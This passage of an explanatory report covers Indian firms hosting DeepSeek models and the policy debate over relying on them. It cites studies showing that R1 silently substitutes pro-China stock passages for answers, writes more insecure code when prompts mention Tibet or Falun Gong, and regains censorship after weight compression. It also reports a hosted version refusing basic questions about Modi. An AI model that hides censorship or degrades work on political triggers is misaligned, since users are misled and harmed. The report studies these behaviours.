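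That set can't be used to measure how often R1 censors, because it includes only questions that R1 censored. To measure that, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics. Across the larger set, only 2.7% of the censored answers were open refusals. The rest were stock passages favourable to China, which R1 gave without reasoning first. A user may not recognise such an answer as censorship. The researchers found no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles. They tested four languages, none of them Indian.

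Results conflict for the distilled models, which made up most of Krutrim's first offer. On the same 10,030 questions, Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of answers from the six distilled models. Fortune (2025) likewise got the 8-billion-parameter version, running on a laptop, to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. But Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama version refused topics critical of the Communist Party. They had the model list sensitive subjects, made six requests about each, and counted a subject as forbidden if the model refused at least three.

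Different methods probably explain part of the gap. Rager and colleagues searched for topics the model refuses, while Naseh and colleagues measured how often it censored its answers to a fixed set of questions, most of them from social media. Even so, 0.15% looks too low as a general estimate of how much that model censors. The small models probably censor much less than R1, but still censor some answers.

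### Flawed code

The weights can also affect work unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested the full R1 without DeepSeek's app or API. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions that varied one irrelevant detail, such as who the code was for. Five attempts at each version produced 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the answers for security flaws, and was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code on a sample that a person had also graded.

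In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable when the prompt contained no politically sensitive detail. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. With 250 answers per variation, that is an increase from about 48 flawed programs to 68. CrowdStrike appears to have highlighted the largest of many differences, and the largest is usually partly due to chance. It reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, so the pattern is probably real, though the size of the Tibet effect is less certain. The distilled Llama-70B, which Krutrim also hosted, was often more biased than R1.

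R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that political training may have given R1 negative associations with these groups, which then affected the code it wrote. India is home to the Tibetan government in exile, so an Indian developer could easily write a prompt that mentions Tibet.

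### Retraining, and Krutrim's own copies

A host can change the weights. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked it their 10,030 questions and found no censorship. The retraining may have reduced accuracy, though. They also got the original R1 to answer 600 of the questions, and one AI judge found its answers more factually accurate than R1-1776's in 62.5% of cases, while another did in 58%.

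Compression can partly undo the retraining. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 resisted censorship at full precision, but refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions returned when they stored its weights at eight bits each. A host therefore needs to test the exact copy it serves, and Krutrim never disclosed the precision of its R1.

Krutrim does not appear to have reported altering its DeepSeek models or testing them for any of these problems. The one published outside test suggests that it changed something. In early 2025 the China Media Project asked Krutrim's DeepSeek service political questions, twice each, and compared the answers with those of unmodified copies on other companies' servers. Krutrim's version discussed China in detail and said that border areas claimed by both India and China are disputed, while the unmodified copies called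 them Chinese. But when asked about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, even just who he is, Krutrim's version replied, "I'm sorry, but I do not have a fully formed response." The unmodified copies answered such questions in detail.

The China Media Project concluded that Krutrim had adapted the model itself, but a filter around the model seems at least as likely to explain the refusals about Modi. The refusals used a fixed sentence, and The Telegraph Online had earlier received identical stock apologies from Krutrim's own chatbot when it asked about Modi and Home Minister Amit Shah. The fuller answers on China are harder to explain with a filter that only blocks answers. Krutrim may have retrained R1 or given it hidden instructions, or the testers may have reached a distilled model, which would have censored less from the start. The last explanation is less convincing because Yotta's chatbot,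 which the China Media Project also tested and identified as a smaller DeepSeek model, still repeated Beijing's positions on Xinjiang and Taiwan.

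## The dispute over relying on a Chinese open model

Hosting DeepSeek's models in India keeps prompts from reaching the Chinese company that built them, but that company will still decide whether to release better ones. Indian politicians and founders often speak of "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it depends on, but they don't agree on what the country has to control. In early 2025, Aggarwal and the IT minister thought DeepSeek was worth using if India controlled the servers and the data, while critics wanted India to control the models as well.

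### The case for using it

Aggarwal argued that using the open model would speed up India's AI development. In a post on 11 February that Outlook Business reported, he wrote that India could use it "to leapfrog our own AI progress". He didn't explain how, but he admitted that Krutrim's own models were far behind the best, and R1 was free to download. Presumably he meant that developers could build on a strong model immediately instead of waiting years for an Indian one, and that Krutrim's researchers could study and retrain it.

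Before DeepSeek became famous, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT services company Infosys, had argued that India should invest in infrastructure such as cloud computing and not invest heavily in foundation models, according to Candid.Technology. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which others build products. On that view, running a foreign model on an Indian cloud is no compromise, because training a weaker Indian model looks like a poor use of scarce money when anyone can download a good one for free.

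The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted India to host DeepSeek and also build its own models. On 30 January 2025 he said "we are very soon going to host DeepSeek on Indian servers", as India had already done with Meta's Llama, according to Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025). His officials had worked out how many servers this would take. At the same event he announced a pool of 18,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, and invited proposals for Indian foundation models. Keshri reported in the Deccan Herald that the government hoped to have an Indian model in six to ten months.

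Vaishnaw also used DeepSeek to defend India's modest spending on AI. Kowatek's *India lauds Chinese AI lab DeepSeek* quotes him as saying "$5.5 million and a very very powerful model". An analysis from George Mason University describes Indian policymakers drawing the same lesson, that a small team with little money could build a competitive model. The $5.5 million is weak support for that lesson because it is DeepSeek's estimate for the chip time in V3's final training run, and it leaves out staff, research and earlier experiments. The analysis compares it with $6.6 billion for OpenAI, which matches the size of a funding round in 2024, not the cost of training a model. If a small team can build such a model that cheaply, India also has less reason to rely on DeepSeek's.

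### Government policy

India has banned more than 300 Chinese-linked apps and services since 2020, including TikTok and WeChat, on national security grounds, so Kowatek called the plan to host DeepSeek "a rare opening for Chinese technology". The two policies can be reconciled, because Chinese companies operate TikTok and WeChat and receive their users' data, whereas an Indian host can run DeepSeek's weights without DeepSeek's involvement. The finance ministry's advice to its staff in early 2025, to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, reflects a similar concern about data. It covered American tools as well as Chinese ones, and the worry was that confidential documents would leave government computers.

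The China Media Project interpreted Vaishnaw as giving Indian companies permission to host DeepSeek, and called this "a major coup" for the Chinese company. But Krutrim didn't need permission, because the weights were public under a permissive licence and the app bans did not cover them. The minister's support probably mattered more as protection against political criticism. In Outlook Business' *Hiranandani's Yotta starts AI chatbot by deploying DeepSeek on Indian servers*, Yotta's chairman, Darshan Hiranandani, describes the company's chatbot as a response to Vaishnaw's "clarion call".

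The government itself appears never to have opened a DeepSeek service. Its official notice of the January event, Digital India's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), covers the GPUs, the call for Indian models, a safety institute and funding for applications, but does not mention DeepSeek. No later report of a government launch has surfaced. Ten months after the event, Bordoloi (2025), in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?*, wrote that the government could not find a generative AI tool it trusted because all of them were foreign, which suggests that officials did not have a DeepSeek service of their own.

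Vaishnaw may have used "we" loosely to mean India and its companies, in which case Krutrim, AceCloud and Yotta carried out his plan within a week. But his talk of server counts suggests he had a government project in mind. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said government departments were using open-weight models internally by November 2026, but he did not name the models.

### What the critics said

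Few Indian critics in early 2025 mentioned Krutrim's DeepSeek service by name. More complained that India had invested too little to have its own equivalent of DeepSeek, the criticism Vaishnaw was answering.

When Aggarwal announced in April 2025 that Krutrim was hosting Meta's Llama 4, and mentioned its DeepSeek models too, an Indian founder criticized the company directly. Aaditya Aanand, who was building a startup called multibagg.ai, asked why a company that had raised $280 million was "excited for hosting an open source model". He wrote that an intern with a good PC could do it in a bedroom, according to Business Today's *Entire offering is just a repackaging* (2025). The $280 million appears to combine Krutrim's $50 million funding round with the $230 million in equity and debt it announced in February. Aanand exaggerated how easy hosting is. An intern could run the 8-billion-parameter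 distilled model at home, but an uncompressed R1 doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s. His underlying point still holds, because any well-funded cloud company could offer the service Krutrim was celebrating.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group outside India, criticised Yotta's chatbot for repeating Beijing's positions under a "sovereign" label and Krutrim's version for refusing to discuss Modi. Colville worried that local control of a model gives power to the host and the government, neither of which will necessarily use it to benefit users.

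At a technology conference in November 2026, Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Bangalore startup Sarvam, argued against dependence on foreign AI, saying, "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." He compared this with colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth, and warned that the country could become a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Running DeepSeek on Indian servers addresses his concern about exporting data, but India still relies on a model developed abroad.

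### Withdrawal, new versions and chips

How much that import matters depends partly on whether the supplier can take it back. Even if DeepSeek deleted R1 from Hugging Face, any copy already on an Indian company's disks would keep working.

Closed models offer no such protection, because their makers run them and can cut a customer off. In June 2026 Krishnan said India wanted assurances from the United States against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs" before building models such as Anthropic's Claude into its public digital systems, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). A Chinese open-weight model is safer in this respect than an American closed one because its weights are published. American open-weight models offer the same protection, and Krutrim's current catalogue includes some from OpenAI and Google.

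The supporters' case is weaker on new versions. An earlier page of Sarvam's documentation offered DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did not accept images, at ₹19.80 per million tokens of new input and ₹59.40 per million of output. According to Sarvam's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, the next version accepts images and costs ₹14 for new input and ₹55 for output, although these are introductory prices until the end of 2026. DeepSeek's research gave Sarvam a better model to sell. If DeepSeek had kept V4.1 private, Sarvam would have had to stay with the old version or switch to another company's model.

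A host can retrain the weights it already has, as Perplexity did with R1, but producing a successor is much harder, especially without DeepSeek's training data. This is a good reason for India to keep training models even if they lag behind DeepSeek's. If the Chinese releases stopped, a country with its own researchers and data could continue developing models, though less capable ones. It is a weaker reason for avoiding the releases in the meantime.

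Neither side of the dispute has a solution to India's dependence on American chips. Krutrim ran R1 on Nvidia's H100s, and an Indian model needs much the same hardware, so replacing DeepSeek with one would end only the dependence on China. Nvidia describes the AI infrastructure Sarvam is building as "sovereign by design", in a case study that lists Nvidia's own H100s, networking, datasets and software among its components. Vaishnaw said in January 2025 that major chip designers were interested in developing GPUs with India (Singh, 2025, *India to host DeepSeek on its servers to address privacy concerns*). Krutrim was also planning its own chips but paused that work in late 2025.

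### Krutrim's own models and its turn to the cloud

Critics also feared that hosting foreign models would replace building Indian ones. Krutrim was doing both in February 2025. When Aggarwal announced the first DeepSeek models on 31 January, he promised news of Krutrim's own research on 4 February, Business Today reported. That day, the company opened its AI Lab and released Krutrim-2, the successor to a 7-billion-parameter language model from January 2024. It also released models for images, speech, search and translation, and a set of tests for Indian languages called BharatBench, according to its announcement in AIwire. The full R1 went online a week later.

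Krutrim then cut dozens of jobs in June 2025, more than 100 in July and about 50 in a third round, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs*. Many of the cuts were in the linguistics team, which shrank from about 600 people to 400. The team prepared training data in languages such as Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi, the work that most distinguished Krutrim from a company reselling foreign models. Krutrim said that phase of the work was complete. Six senior executives had also left since April, including the heads of AI data and cloud architecture.

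By May 2026 Krutrim was presenting itself as a cloud company. Rediff's *Krutrim's Strategic Pivot* (2026) carries a PTI report that Krutrim earned about ₹300 crore (₹3 billion) in revenue in the financial year to March 2026, three times the previous year's, and made its first annual profit, with a margin above 10%. The report credits a reorganisation in late 2025 that moved money and staff into cloud services. It also describes the cloud as free of "external dependencies", which is hard to reconcile with its use of Nvidia chips. Outlook Business had reported earlier in 2026 that much of the cloud's revenue came from other Ola companies. The exact share is unclear, so the growth may have come more from Aggarwal's other businesses than from outside customers.

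Hosting DeepSeek probably didn't cause this change, even though the change came afterwards, as critics had predicted. Renting the chips to run R1 for the eighteen days it was priced at ₹1 per million tokens would have cost about $14,000, a tiny fraction of the $230 million investment Krutrim had just announced. Weak demand for Krutrim's products and the loss of senior staff are more plausible causes. There is also no sign that income from hosting DeepSeek funded Krutrim's research. The ₹300 crore covers the whole cloud business, and a model sold at that price can't have contributed much to it.

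### The same argument over Sarvam

Sarvam was much more open to this criticism than Krutrim. In mid-November 2026 it opened Token Factory, which sells access to several models through one API and runs them on GPUs in India. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own. The Chinese models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Sarvam announced the service on 17 November, the day Business Standard reported Raghavan's warning about a digital colony.

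The main difference was that Sarvam had public support, while Krutrim paid for its work with private equity and debt. Sarvam was one of the first startups to receive subsidised computing under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme of about ₹10,370 crore meant partly to reduce India's reliance on foreign technology. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) gives this as the reason the launch came under scrutiny. Critics could accuse Aggarwal of overselling, but Sarvam was selling foreign models after taking public support to build an alternative to them. The timing also differed, because India had nothing comparable to R1 in early 2025, whereas Sarvam already had its own 105-billion-parameter model when it began selling its competitors' models.

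Bordoloi put the objection bluntly: public money was subsidising GPUs that mainly hosted Chinese models. He nevertheless defended the service, arguing that hosting revenue could keep Sarvam alive while it did the harder research. (His publisher, Sify, is a cloud company and has an interest in the answer.)

The founders denied the charge about the GPUs. Raghavan told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by Business Standard, that the chips behind Token Factory "are entirely funded by private money". His co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, said the subsidised chips had been used to train Sarvam's own model. If that is right, Bordoloi's version of the complaint is wrong, but a milder version would still hold, because a company that gets subsidised chips for training has more private money left for hosting.

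Raghavan also argued that Indians who use foreign services pay twice, once for the tokens and again with their data, and that Token Factory spares them the second payment. Kumar's case was commercial. Building models is expensive, and selling tokens brings in money to pay for it. Sarvam's figure of 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash allows a rough check. Suppose its traffic has the same mix of cached input, new input and output as DeepSeek reported for its own service in 2025. At Sarvam's prices, including ₹0.25 for cached input, the average comes to about ₹16.80 per million tokens:

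450,000 million tokens × ₹16.80 ≈ ₹7.6 million a day, or about ₹276 crore a year

This figure is probably too high, since agents resend the same long instructions and so use more cached input, and large customers may get discounts. Sarvam also has to pay for the chips out of it. Still, the figure is close to Krutrim's entire revenue for the year to March 2026. Hosting on this scale could fund some research, but probably not a frontier model by itself. For comparison, the government had committed ₹1,058 crore in computing subsidies to all foundation model builders by October 2026, according to an analysis by the news site ThePrint that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite.

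Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think the questions about Sarvam are legitimate but blame the government more than the company. Model builders received 83% of the committed subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%. Some researchers got ₹18. The two writers argue that backing a few chosen companies does not create an industry, which would also need chips, data, security products and many small experiments. This seems a better criticism than the one about Chinese models, because closing Sarvam's Token Factory would not give India more researchers able to build a replacement for DeepSeek.

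The government sided with Sarvam. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reports that Krishnan said on 25 November, "we do not see any misuse of the support". He argued that AI companies need revenue and said the government was still backing Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model. He said he was relying partly on what Sarvam had told the ministry, so this was not an independent audit. He also defended open-weight models as a way to keep data in the country, much as Vaishnaw had in January 2025.

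The government may go further for the most sensitive work. A week before Sarvam's launch, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) quoted unnamed officials on a plan to favour Indian models in critical sectors such as defence and aerospace. One official said the plan could include asking critical departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. The article also reported a claim that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading ones, but it did not explain how this was measured. A ban based on who developed a model would presumably rule out DeepSeek in those departments even on an Indian server. Krishnan's remarks suggest that other offices could keep using foreign open-weight models. The government does not appear to have published such a rule yet.
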